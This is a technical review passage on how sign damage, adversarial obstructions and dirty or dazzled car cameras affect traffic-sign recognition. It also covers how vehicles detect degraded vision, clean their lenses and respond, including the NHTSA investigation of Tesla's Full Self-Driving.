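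Ordinary wear seems to do less harm than a large obstruction. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a classifier with no special training correctly identified 90.1% of real signs with damage such as cracks, rust, fading and dirt. The eight classifiers in the same study identified between 83% and 98% of the clean signs in one test set. Adding realistic artificial damage to the training pictures raised accuracy on the real damaged signs to 95.4%.

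No published research appears to measure how recognition changes when real mud covers a real sign, though carmakers may have tested this privately. Collections of damaged signs include some dirty ones but mix dirt with other defects. A useful and fairly simple experiment would be to photograph the same sign clean and then with measured amounts of mud on different parts of its face, at several distances and in wet and dry conditions.

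### A leaf that lands by chance

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) searched for the most harmful place to put a leaf on a road sign. Etim pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto pictures of five American signs, trying positions across the whole sign, eight orientations, and sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area. The target was LISA-CNN, a small classifier of the kind attacked with RP2.

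The search found leaf placements that fooled the classifier for 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. All three leaves made it classify a merge sign as a pedestrian crossing, with about 97% confidence. None worked on the yield sign, and only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign. These results fit the argument about redundancy. Yield and stop signs have distinctive shapes, but US merge and pedestrian-crossing signs are both yellow diamonds with a black symbol, so hiding the symbol removes the main difference between them.

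Even signs with distinctive shapes can be misread. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* searched for one position where a plain black or white rectangle would cause misreadings of a stop, a yield and a merge sign. With one or two rectangles in the best position, LISA-CNN misread nearly every sign. The most effective single black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size, or about a fifth of its area, and the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was over 80%. Larger black rectangles were generally more effective, but white ones worked best at a medium size, which is further evidence that area alone doesn't determine the harm.

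These searches provide limited evidence about accidental obstructions. If the software tries a leaf everywhere on a yield sign and the model never misreads the sign, a leaf that lands there by chance probably won't cause a misreading either. But if the search succeeds, we know only that at least one position causes a misreading. The harmful positions might be one in a hundred or one in two. To estimate the risk from falling leaves, researchers would have to count all the harmful positions rather than report only the most harmful one.

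A proper control would put the same object at a random position on the same sign, but papers on attacks rarely seem to include one. The nearest equivalent is the test described earlier, in which Kühr and colleagues moved their infrared disc to where they expected it to have little effect. For ResNet-50, careful placement made a very large difference at 5 metres and none at 20. At 5 metres, a random position might have worked better than the deliberately poor one they chose.

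Irshad and colleagues give another way to compare aimed and unaimed damage. They trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, then searched for realistic-looking damage that would make a classifier misread a sign. The resulting signs had cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt. On average, the pictures fooled the classifiers they were made for 91% of the time on one set of signs and 93% on another.

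Irshad and colleagues then showed the same damaged pictures to classifiers that hadn't guided the search. These classifiers misread an average of 45% to 64% of the pictures in the first set and 28% to 41% in the second, depending on which model the damage was made for. The covered area was identical, so the original targets had higher error rates because the damage was tailored to them. Even the other classifiers' rates probably overstate the effect of random damage, since different classifiers share some weaknesses.

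Real damage caused errors in only about 10% of cases, but we can't attribute the whole difference between real and artificial damage to optimisation. The artificial damage may have been more severe, because the software could intensify it until the attack worked.

The number of attempts also matters. The search tried 30 versions of the damage at each of up to 15 strengths, or as many as 450 versions. Suppose that a random pattern of damage has only a 1 in 200 chance of fooling a classifier. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 450 would work is:

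1 − 0.995⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

A search can therefore succeed 90% of the time even when random damage is almost harmless. This is only an illustration, because the real attempts weren't independent and the search also built on its most promising patterns. But it shows why a high attack success rate doesn't mean that cars will misread most weathered signs.

### How common damaged signs are

The risk on the road depends on both how often signs are damaged and how badly the damage affects recognition. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) uses 970 pairs of pictures from the UK authority National Highways. Each pair shows a sign undamaged and again at inspection, and is labelled for defects such as dirty, aged and vandalised faces.

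About 40% of the inspected signs in this set had a defect. The most common defect was a loose or detached face, with 184 examples, and the least common was vandalism, with 20. The set was assembled to train software and is not a random sample of British signs. It has no category for snow or overgrown branches.

Other collections have the same limitation. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) grades defects by severity, from slight colour changes to dense foliage that blocks the view. Of its 706 pictures of damaged signs, the researchers collected 89, took 317 from a public set, and added the damage to the other 300 by computer. *MFL-YOLO* (2023) started with 503 pictures of real signs that were bent, worn, cracked or tilted, and expanded them to 2,165 by flipping, cropping and adjusting the pictures.

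To estimate how often cars encounter unreadable signs, a road authority would need to survey a random sample of signs repeatedly throughout the year. Fading builds up slowly and lasts until someone replaces the sign, but snow may be gone by the afternoon. A yearly summer inspection would therefore find faded signs but miss those that snow covers in winter.

### People and damaged signs

*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) summarises earlier research on images in general, which found that people coped well with noise and other faults, while classifiers struggled with faults they hadn't seen in training. The paper's own experiment tested 108 classifiers on artificially degraded signs but didn't test people. Networks outperformed people in a contest on GTSRB, but it used mostly ordinary pictures, so neither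 result settles whether people read damaged signs much better than machines do.

In the CURE tests, codec errors at level 1, which was supposed to leave the signs as visible as before, still cut every classifier's accuracy by at least 30%. But Temel and colleagues acknowledge that people can also find signs with codec errors hard to recognise, so the level may have been harsher than intended. Irshad and colleagues showed 32 people their artificially damaged signs and asked how realistic the signs looked, but not what they meant. The damaged signs scored an average of 3.66 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.17 for real signs.

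A fair test would also have to separate signs that are still identifiable from signs that now appear to show something else. Enough of a stop sign is usually visible behind a branch that hides half of it, so a model that fails to identify it has missed information a person could use. But if snow has made an 80 look clearly like a 60, the correct number is no longer visible, and a driver who doesn't know the road will probably misread it too.

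## Mud, water and dirt on the camera

Unlike mud on a road sign, which affects every car that passes, mud on a camera affects only one car, but it can interfere with every sign on the route. It also looks different in the picture. A camera focused on the road can't also focus on dirt a few centimetres away, so a speck on the glass shows up as a soft, faint patch instead of a sharp dark spot.

How dirty the glass gets depends on where the camera is. *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset of car-camera images, notes that the front camera sits behind the windshield, while surround-view cameras are usually exposed to the weather. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) says the dirt usually comes from mud or water splashed up by tyres, or from dust in the wind. Traffic sign recognition normally uses the front camera, so the dirt that matters most is on the outside of the windshield, where the wipers can remove some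 of it.

### Dim patches and blind spots

Light from a distant point reaches the camera as a parallel beam as wide as the lens opening. The beam crosses a small area of the glass in front of the lens, and any dirt there blocks part of it. Beams from neighbouring points cross overlapping areas of the glass, so a speck's shadow in the image has soft edges.

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe the result with a simple model:

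brightness in the picture = brightness of the scene × share of light transmitted + scattered light

The dirt scatters light from elsewhere, such as the sun or the sky, into the lens. Gu and colleagues checked this part of the model by projecting black and white checkerboards onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any brightness there came from light scattered by the dirt. The amount of scattered light depended on the total light reaching the lens, not on what was behind the dirt. The model's prediction for a fully lit scene was off by 0.6% on average.

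Suppose a sign's white background has a brightness of 0.8 and its black digits 0.1, a ratio of 8 to 1. If dirt on the camera transmits half the light and adds 0.3 in scattered light, the background falls to 0.7 and the digits rise to 0.35. The ratio drops to 2 to 1, but the digits are still present in the image. When the sun is low, even if it is just outside the picture, the same dirt scatters more light and reduces the contrast further.

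If the dirt lets no light through, the camera records nothing about the scene behind it. Gu and colleagues considered this unusual for lens dirt, but they used a Canon EOS 20D, whose lenses usually have much wider openings than those of a small car camera.

The size of the opening matters because a speck narrower than the opening can't block the whole beam. If the opening is 3 mm wide, a round 1 mm speck covers at most a ninth of its area, so at least 89% of the light still gets through. A blob wider than the opening can block the beam completely, which creates a blind core surrounded by a dimmer region:

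width of the blind core ≈ (width of blob − width of opening) ÷ distance between them

width of the whole shadow ≈ (width of blob + width of opening) ÷ distance between them

These formulas give angles in radians, and one radian is about 57.3 degrees. For a 5 mm blob of mud 50 mm in front of a 3 mm opening, the core is 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 radians wide, or about 2.3 degrees. The whole shadow is 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16 radians wide, or about 9 degrees. A 0.6-metre sign 50 metres away spans 0.7 degrees, so the core can cover it completely.

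The same blob blocks far more of an exposed camera's view. At 5 mm from the opening, its blind core would be about 23 degrees wide. Small specks, by contrast, can disappear when they are close to the lens. *Restoring an Image* (2013) describes the classic method of putting the camera right up against a dirty window so that the dirt is completely out of focus. This works only if the dirt is smaller than the lens opening.

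Water lets most of the light through but bends it, so it can blur the scene as well as dim it. At 50 metres, where a digit's stroke is about a pixel wide, a blur of 3 or 4 pixels would make the number unreadable, though a detector might still find the sign. Distant signs are small in the image, and Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection* that blur from the lens itself affected small objects disproportionately.

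Software can partly undo this damage. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) treats the problem as two tasks, sharpening what is blurred and filling in what is missing. Filling in may produce a convincing picture of a road, but it can't recover a speed limit the camera never recorded.

### When a hidden sign reappears

As the car approaches a roadside sign, the sign moves away from the centre of the picture and can leave the blind core. On a straight road, a sign 3 metres to the side of the camera is 3.4 degrees off the camera's axis at 50 metres and 11.3 degrees off at 15 metres. The table shows what happens if the core of the 5 mm blob is centred on the sign at 50 metres. It leaves out the sign's height.

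| Distance | Time left at 50 km/h | Angle off-axis | Effect of the blob on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3.6 s | 3.4° | Hides all of it |
| 41 m | 3.0 s | 4.2° | Hides all but one edge |
| 33 m | 2.4 s | 5.2° | Dims it heavily |
| 27 m | 1.9 s | 6.3° | Blocks about half its light |
| 19 m | 1.4 s | 9.0° | None |
| 15 m | 1.1 s | 11.3° | None |

A single blob won't necessarily make the car miss the sign. The car has a completely clear view for the last 1.4 seconds, and three of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested could store a sign after seeing it for one second. At 130 km/h, however, the clear view lasts only about half a second.

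How long a sign stays hidden also depends on the kind of dirt. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that thick mud dries quickly and stays in the same place in the picture, while water and foam move. A sign behind dried mud stays hidden until it moves out of the area the mud blocks completely. This can take longer on a bend, where the sign may stay in nearly the same direction from the camera. A moving water drop can uncover a sign, but another drop may then cover it.

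Heavy soiling makes it much less likely that the sign will reappear. Between 50 and 15 metres, the sign moves across nearly 8 degrees of the picture, or about four areas the size of the blind core. If mud blocks half of all such areas at random, the chance that all four are blocked is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it blocks 90% of them, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Both figures are probably too low, especially the first, because real mud tends to splash across neighbouring areas.

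### Tests with artificial dirt

In *Occluded nuScenes*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) altered recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving scenes captured with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. To test dirty cameras under controlled conditions, they added artificial dirt, water, scratches and haze to the camera pictures. They also wrote software that damages the radar and lidar data.

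Their formula for dirt is:

I′ = min(max(I + α · (M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0), 255)

I is a pixel's original brightness and I′ is its new brightness. The three M terms are layers of dirt patches, which the software resizes, rotates and places at random. The patches are stronger over bright parts of the picture. The opacity, α, ranges from 0.1 for light dirt to 0.3 for heavy dirt, and the researchers also varied how densely the patches covered the picture. The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 (black) and 255 (white).

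This model differs from the one Gu and colleagues tested because it adds the dirt to the scene without first multiplying the scene by the share of light the dirt transmits. If the artificial layer darkens a white background from 200 to 170 and a black digit from 40 to 10, the difference between them stays at 160. Real dirt that transmitted half the light would reduce the difference to 80. The artificial dirt erases detail only when it pushes both values to the same limit.

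The researchers measured the damage with structural similarity, a score that equals 1 when two pictures are identical. The three levels of dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88, so even the "light" level changed the pictures a lot. Water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45, and the haze by only 0.074.

Kumar and colleagues also report how the damage affected three driving models. The first two mark areas on an overhead map of the car's surroundings, and the third draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. Scores are out of 100.

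| Task | Model | Clean | Damaged | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle segmentation (marking where vehicles are) | SimpleBEV | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| Map segmentation (marking roads and similar features) | BEVCar | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15.2% |
| 3D object detection | BEVFusion | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14.1% |

The table doesn't specify the kind of damage, its severity or the affected sensor, so the three drops can't be compared with each other. The first drop probably comes from dirty cameras, because its clean score of 47.4 matches the one *BEVCar* (Schramm, Vödisch and colleagues, 2024) lists for SimpleBEV with cameras alone.

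BEVCar's 70.9 comes from a version that uses cameras and radar. Schramm and colleagues calculated it by averaging the scores for vehicles and drivable road, so it isn't purely a map score. BEVCar averaged only 54.3 over all the map features, including crossings and walkways. One of the studies cited for the map task, *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception* (2025), gives BEVCar 53.6 with damaged camera pictures, instead of 60.1. The two results may come from different kinds or amounts of damage.

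The source of the third drop is the least clear. The study cited for it is *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), but neither 56.6 nor 48.6 appears there. That study found a much larger drop of 41.3%, from 35.6 to 20.9, when the system used only cameras, and a drop of only 4.1% when it also used a clean lidar.

The 41.3% drop came from blurring parts of the picture in the shape of real dirt patterns from WoodScape. Occluded nuScenes creates its haze in nearly the same way, but the haze barely changed the similarity score, so similarity to the clean picture is a poor guide to how well a model will perform.

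The software for the artificial dirt and water came from Baris, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*. They studied vehicle detection on compressed video, which a car may need because its cameras produce so much data. Compressing the video by as much as 70 to 1 made little difference on its own. Adding artificial dirt to the compressed video reduced accuracy by 7% to 90%. Training on damaged pictures improved performance by up to 35%, but accuracy could still fall by 90% when the dirt affected more than 80% of the pixels.

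None of these tests involved reading signs, and their results don't necessarily apply to it. At 25 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 4 degrees, so it would extend beyond both sides of the 2.3-degree blind core. A 0.6-metre sign spans only 1.4 degrees and could still be hidden completely. Reading signs also requires finer distinctions than detecting vehicles, such as telling a 3 from an 8. Dirt that covers a sign in the image may therefore impair sign reading more than vehicle detection, but the same dirt does little harm if the sign appears in a clean part of the image.

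### Real dirt

The soiling part of WoodScape contains 5,000 pictures with real dirt or water on the lens. People outlined the soiled areas and labelled them as opaque, which usually means mud or dust, or transparent, which usually means water or ice. Water often produces opaque areas too. The pictures are good evidence of what real dirt looks like, but not of how much it reduces software's accuracy in recognising the road, because the associated test only measures how well software recognises the dirt.

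Later work on surround-view cameras has mostly also aimed to detect dirt, so that the car can switch on a cleaning system. *Let's Get Dirty* illustrates how strongly a large water drop on a real lens can affect object detection, but the dataset released with it, Dirty WoodScape, contains artificial dirt. *SoilingNet* (2019) says that soiling seriously degrades a car's vision, although software may still work well in the clean parts of the picture, as the optics would suggest. The labels are also uncertain, because different people may grade the same dirt differently, as *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) points out.

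For signs, most measurements come from the CURE datasets described earlier, in which Temel and colleagues simulated a dirty lens by laying pictures of dusty lenses over clean video. The simulated dirt sharply reduced one detector's recall, while the other detector already missed nearly every sign in clean video. When Temel and colleagues added damaged pictures from a driving simulator to the training set, all seven of their simple classifiers for cropped signs became more accurate on dirty-lens pictures, by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

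The network that Kaur and colleagues tested already recognised cropped signs so well through a dirty lens that discarding the worst pictures raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Finding a sign through dirt may be harder than identifying a cropped one, but these studies used different models, so comparing them can't show whether it is.

*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* reports that some pictures in older collections, LISA and two Chinese datasets, were taken through lenses that were actually dirty. Nobody had labelled these pictures as dirty, so they can't be used to calculate a separate accuracy score without further work.

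There doesn't seem to be a published, controlled test of sign recognition through a lens with real dirt on it. Such a test could adapt an earlier experiment described in *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), in which researchers dripped water on one camera's lens and kept a second camera clean while both recorded the same scene. Driving two cameras past several hundred signs, with measured amounts of mud or water on one lens, would show how many signs the system missed or misread because of the dirt.

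### What radar and lidar can replace

Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so a car that has them can still locate obstacles when a camera is dirty. The BEVFusion study by Kumar and colleagues shows how much lidar can help, using scores for 3D object detection.

| Condition | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 35.6 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Dirty cameras | 20.9 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
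| 90% of lidar points missing | 35.6 | 34.1 | 50.1 |

With dirty cameras, the combined system did slightly better than the lidar alone. But the test measured how well the system found objects. A lidar is much worse at reading what is printed on them, because it records separate points without the colour and fine texture of a photograph.

If a lidar spreads 32 beams evenly over 40 degrees vertically, neighbouring beams are about 1.1 metres apart at 50 metres, so a 0.6-metre sign could fall between two of them. At 10 metres, two or three beams would hit the sign, which might be enough to show that something is there but not to read a number. A denser lidar could outline the sign and perhaps recognise the octagon of a stop sign, but speed limit signs have the same shape whatever the number. The points would have to be about 0.03 degrees apart to put even one on every 3-centimetre stroke of a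 digit at 50 metres.

Automotive radar gives even less detail. In tests with clean cameras, adding radar raised BEVCar's score for vehicles from 48.8 to 58.4, but raised its score for all map features only from 50.5 to 54.3. Radar is more useful for finding solid objects than for recognising markings on a flat surface.

Lidar sensors can get dirty too. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) lists road dirt on the sensor cover among lidar's limitations, though simple maintenance can deal with dirt that builds up slowly. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) tested two car lidars by releasing clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate in front of them. The dust produced false points and reduced the number and strength of the points from a car and a truck behind it. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse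 Weather* (2023) found that rain affected lidar much more than radar.

For the results in the table above, Kumar and colleagues simulated bad weather by deleting lidar points at random. The combined system still scored 64.0 with 60% of the points missing, because the remaining points were spread over the whole scene. Mud on the lidar's cover could instead remove every point in one direction and leave the others untouched.

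Some combined systems also depend too heavily on the lidar to work with cameras alone. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tested three systems that use both cameras and lidar. Without any lidar data, all three scored zero, even though their cameras still worked. A modified design raised the scores to between 32.8 and 34.7, close to the 35.6 that BEVFusion achieved with cameras alone.

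When a camera is dirty, the best backup for reading signs is a second one. If it sits 5 centimetres to the side, it views the same sign through a different part of the windshield, so the 5 mm blob won't block its view. A large splash could still block both cameras. A map can also supply the usual speed limit, except where roadworks have changed it.

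## Whether the car notices that it cannot see

A dirty or dazzled camera is less dangerous if the car can detect the problem and react. Degradation detection is software that checks whether the camera can still see well enough, and warns the driver or hands over control if it can't. The software can miss a real loss of vision, so that the car drives on, or raise a false alarm when the picture is good enough.

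Such software usually reacts when a score crosses a threshold, so it has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a sign detector. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does next. An unnecessary wash wastes some fluid, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway could cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to wash the lens even when the evidence is weak, but to require strong evidence before stopping the car.

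### Finding dirt in the picture

Software can look for dirt in the picture as a whole, in separate tiles, or in every pixel. *SoilingNet* treats these as the same task with different tile sizes. A single result for the whole picture is enough to switch on a washer, but a finer map also shows which parts of the view the car can still use.

*TiledSoilingNet*, a paper by researchers at the car supplier Valeo, divided each picture from four surround-view cameras into a 4-by-4 grid of tiles. Its network labelled each tile as clean or as covered by transparent, semi-transparent or opaque dirt. The table combines the three kinds of dirt and shows how often the network made each of the two errors.

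| True state of the tile | Labelled clean | Labelled dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| Transparent dirt | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Semi-transparent dirt | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Opaque dirt | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The network missed very little dirt, but its false alarms would be a problem on the road. A third of the test tiles were dirty, far more than on a normal drive. If only 1% of tiles were dirty and the error rates stayed the same, about 90% of the tiles labelled dirty would be clean.

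The car can reduce false alarms by requiring several dirty tiles before it reacts. Earlier systems switched on the washer when most of the tiles were dirty. If errors in different tiles were independent, 78% of completely clean pictures would have at least one tile wrongly labelled dirty (1 − 0.91¹⁶), but almost none would have nine or more. But a majority rule ignores small patches. If a front camera's view is 60 degrees wide, each tile in a row of four covers about 15 degrees. The 5 mm blob of mud in the previous section, whose whole shadow is 9 degrees wide, could fit inside one tile and still hide a distant speed limit sign.

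Giving each tile a single label also loses information. Suppose the network scores a tile as 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. The tile would be labelled clean because that score is the highest, even though the three kinds of dirt add up to 53%. *TiledSoilingNet* therefore proposes estimating how much of each tile each kind of dirt covers. This takes about a tenth of the computing time of labelling every pixel with an equivalent network.

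Some of the false alarms occurred because the network mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. Glare shouldn't trigger the washer, because washing can't remove it, but the car still needs to react because the camera has lost part of its view. The software therefore has to identify what is obscuring the view as well as where.

### Flaws in the test pictures

In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), Filip Beránek and two colleagues used the 5,000 pictures that Valeo had released in WoodScape to test nine networks that label every pixel. The networks labelled between 91.2% and 94.0% of the pixels correctly, compared with 87.4% of tiles for *TiledSoilingNet*.

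This comparison is weak evidence that pixel labels are better. Beránek and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't directly comparable, because Valeo trained and tested its network on a much larger, private set. They also describe Valeo's tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, but the 87.4% comes from pictures divided into a 4 by 4 grid of large tiles. A large tile often contains several kinds of dirt, so no single label can describe it fully. About half of *TiledSoilingNet*'s errors only confused one kind of dirt with another, and its accuracy at telling clean from dirty was about 94%.

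A more important finding is that WoodScape's official division has data leakage between the training set and the test set. Its pictures come in sequences of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same camera and scene, and frames from one sequence appear in both sets. A network can therefore score well by remembering a particular splash of mud from training, even if it cannot recognise a new one. Beránek and colleagues made a new division that keeps each sequence together, with 4,503 pictures for training and 497 for testing.

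They also checked the labels by hand and found 685 pictures with obvious errors, such as an outline that stopped partway through the dirt, and 519 with ambiguous labels. In about 1,375 pictures, people had labelled the same kind of dirt as transparent in one picture and semi-transparent in another. If these groups don't overlap, about half of the public pictures have a labelling problem.

Removing the pictures with errors and unclear labels from the training set barely changed the networks' accuracy. Removing the inconsistent ones as well made most of the networks worse, probably because it left far fewer pictures. But the test pictures kept their original labels, so a network that correctly identifies the dirt is scored as wrong when the test label is wrong. This experiment therefore can't show how much good labels help.

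The private Valeo set may also have lacked variety. Accuracy fell when the researchers flipped the training pictures and varied their brightness, which usually helps a network cope with new scenes. They suspected that the set had so few different scenes that the network could do well by memorising them. The error rates in the table above may therefore be too low for dirt that was not in the training pictures.

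### Checks over time and between sensors

A single picture may not show whether a grey patch is a cloud or a film of mud, but several pictures can, because dirt stays in the same place on the camera while the road moves past. Dirt that lets half the light through also halves the variation in brightness behind it. If a clean part of the picture varies by 40 brightness levels over a minute and a similar part varies by only 20, dirt may be blocking half the light there. This method works only while the car is moving and the light scattered by the dirt stays fairly constant, and it would be slow to detect a sudden splash.

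Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, tested a simpler check over time on fixed surveillance cameras. It looks for a cover that removes the texture from the picture and for sudden changes in brightness. In one test set, it detected 66.7% of the problems it was designed for, but only 1.6% of the others. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, but at 95% confidence that is still compatible with a true rate of one every three hours. At that rate, a driver who spends an hour a day in the car could get a false alarm twice a week.

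The car can also compare sensors. If two cameras point the same way and only one detects a sign, the other may be dirty. A camera may also be obstructed if it finds no sign where the map lists one. Comparing cameras can fail in fog or low sun, which can prevent both from detecting the sign.

### Scoring the camera's health

A sign reader's own confidence isn't a reliable warning, because a network can remain confident when the picture is poor. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, proposes a separate network that examines each picture for 12 kinds of degradation, including fog, glare, blur and lens occlusion. It gives each one a severity s from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health score:

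health = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Each exponent k weights one kind of degradation by how dangerous it is. Aher calls a camera healthy if it scores at least 0.9, degraded between 0.6 and 0.9, and critical below 0.6. The table shows the score for a picture with only one problem, of severity 0.3.

| Problem | Weight | Health score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | 0.52 | Critical |
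| Glare | 1.65 | 0.56 | Critical |
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.63 | Degraded |
| Image compression | 0.76 | 0.76 | Degraded |

Multiplying the terms lets one serious problem lower the whole score. A simple average over the 12 kinds would give 0.975 in all four cases, and the car would treat the camera as healthy.

Aher trained the network on driving pictures with artificial damage, then increased the damage to see when YOLOv8 would stop detecting objects. It stopped for seven of the 12 kinds of damage. With the warning set at a health score of 0.8, the warning came before the failure by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. This is encouraging, but the scale doesn't measure time. In slowly thickening fog, the driver might get minutes of warning, but when a car leaves a tunnel and faces a low sun, the severity can jump past the warning and failure points at once.

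The network also marks which parts of the picture are unreliable, so the car can give more weight to a sign in a clean area than to one behind a smear. This doesn't help when the detector misses a sign entirely. To handle that case, the car would have to treat the dirty area as possibly hiding a sign, and perhaps stop displaying an old speed limit once that limit may no longer apply.

### Cleaning the lens

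The best response to dirt is to remove it. Exposed cameras, which the wipers can't reach, need their own washers, air jets or coatings. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes several options. Water-repellent sprays wear off and must be reapplied often. One ultrasonic device shakes drops off the lens, but it costs over 100 euros and cleans only one camera.

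Researchers built a system that costs less than 100 euros and blows air across several lenses at once. They tested it on one camera of a research car in December rain, using a small YOLO model to detect a pedestrian. The model detected the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain without the air jet, and 41.6% in rain with it.

The jet made detection five times as frequent, but the model still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames. The test was small, with 100 seconds of video for each condition. The researchers recorded the two rain videos separately with the same camera, so a change in the rain could explain some of the difference. They didn't test the jet on mud, and dried mud would probably be much harder to blow away than water.

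Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars have an automated cleaning system with heating elements, which keeps the sensors clear so that a car can continue without pulling over. The cars also combine cameras with radar and lidar. Waymo says that they already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow to prepare for harsher winters. It doesn't say how often the cleaning fails or how often blocked sensors force a car to stop, so outsiders can't judge how well the system works.

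### Slowing down, warning and stopping

If cleaning doesn't work, the car can slow down, which gives the camera more frames of each sign and shortens the braking distance. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If its camera can detect a stop sign from 50 metres away, the car can stop in time from speeds of up to about 64 km/h. If dirt or fog halves that distance, the maximum drops to about 42 km/h. Waymo says that its cars automatically adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect a slippery road, and that it decides when to operate based on local conditions. A taxi company can keep its cars out of bad weather more easily than a private owner who is already on the road.

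A driver-assistance system can also warn the driver, but it must do so early enough for the driver to stop. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop, so the warning must come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. A driver who is looking away will need longer to work out what is wrong.

In a handover, the system stops driving and the driver takes full control. Driving then no longer depends on the camera, but this works only if the driver is ready. Aher suggests cautious measures, such as a longer following distance, when the camera is degraded, and a warning, a handover or a minimal-risk manoeuvre when its condition is critical. A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the car to the safest state it can reach without help, usually a stop.

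For a car with no driver, stopping may be the only option. Where it stops matters because a stationary car in a traffic lane is an obstacle. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public records, and nothing known about the crashes links them to poor visibility. But they show why a car that can't see should stop at the roadside rather than in its lane, if it can get there safely.

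### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public evidence on how production cars detect a degraded camera view comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and it relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began removing radar from this task in mid-2021, it also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

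The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

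In a November 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, NHTSA also suggested that drivers might not realise they were responsible for deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD. It asked Tesla to list every warning the system could give about poor visibility, and to say how long before each crash the last warning had appeared.

#### What the regulator found

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. By the calculation above, an alert that late leaves a driver almost no chance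 to stop.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

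NHTSA says its concerns apply to both the original software and the updated version. But it also says it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so little is publicly known about how well the newer version works. The regulator planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. It also thought gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

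The case is only indirect evidence about road signs. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the fatal crash involved a pedestrian. None of the public summaries mentions a misread sign or mud on a lens. Glare or fog that hides a car can also hide a sign, but the case doesn't show how often this happens or whether it has caused a crash.

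The regulator's definition also leaves out most dirt on the camera, because it covers only conditions that "the vehicle cannot clear". It gives rain as an example of something the vehicle may be able to clear, using its wipers. Washing the camera does not help in fog, so the car has to slow down, warn the driver or stop. The investigation therefore tests those responses, but not whether the car would notice a muddy lens and clean it.

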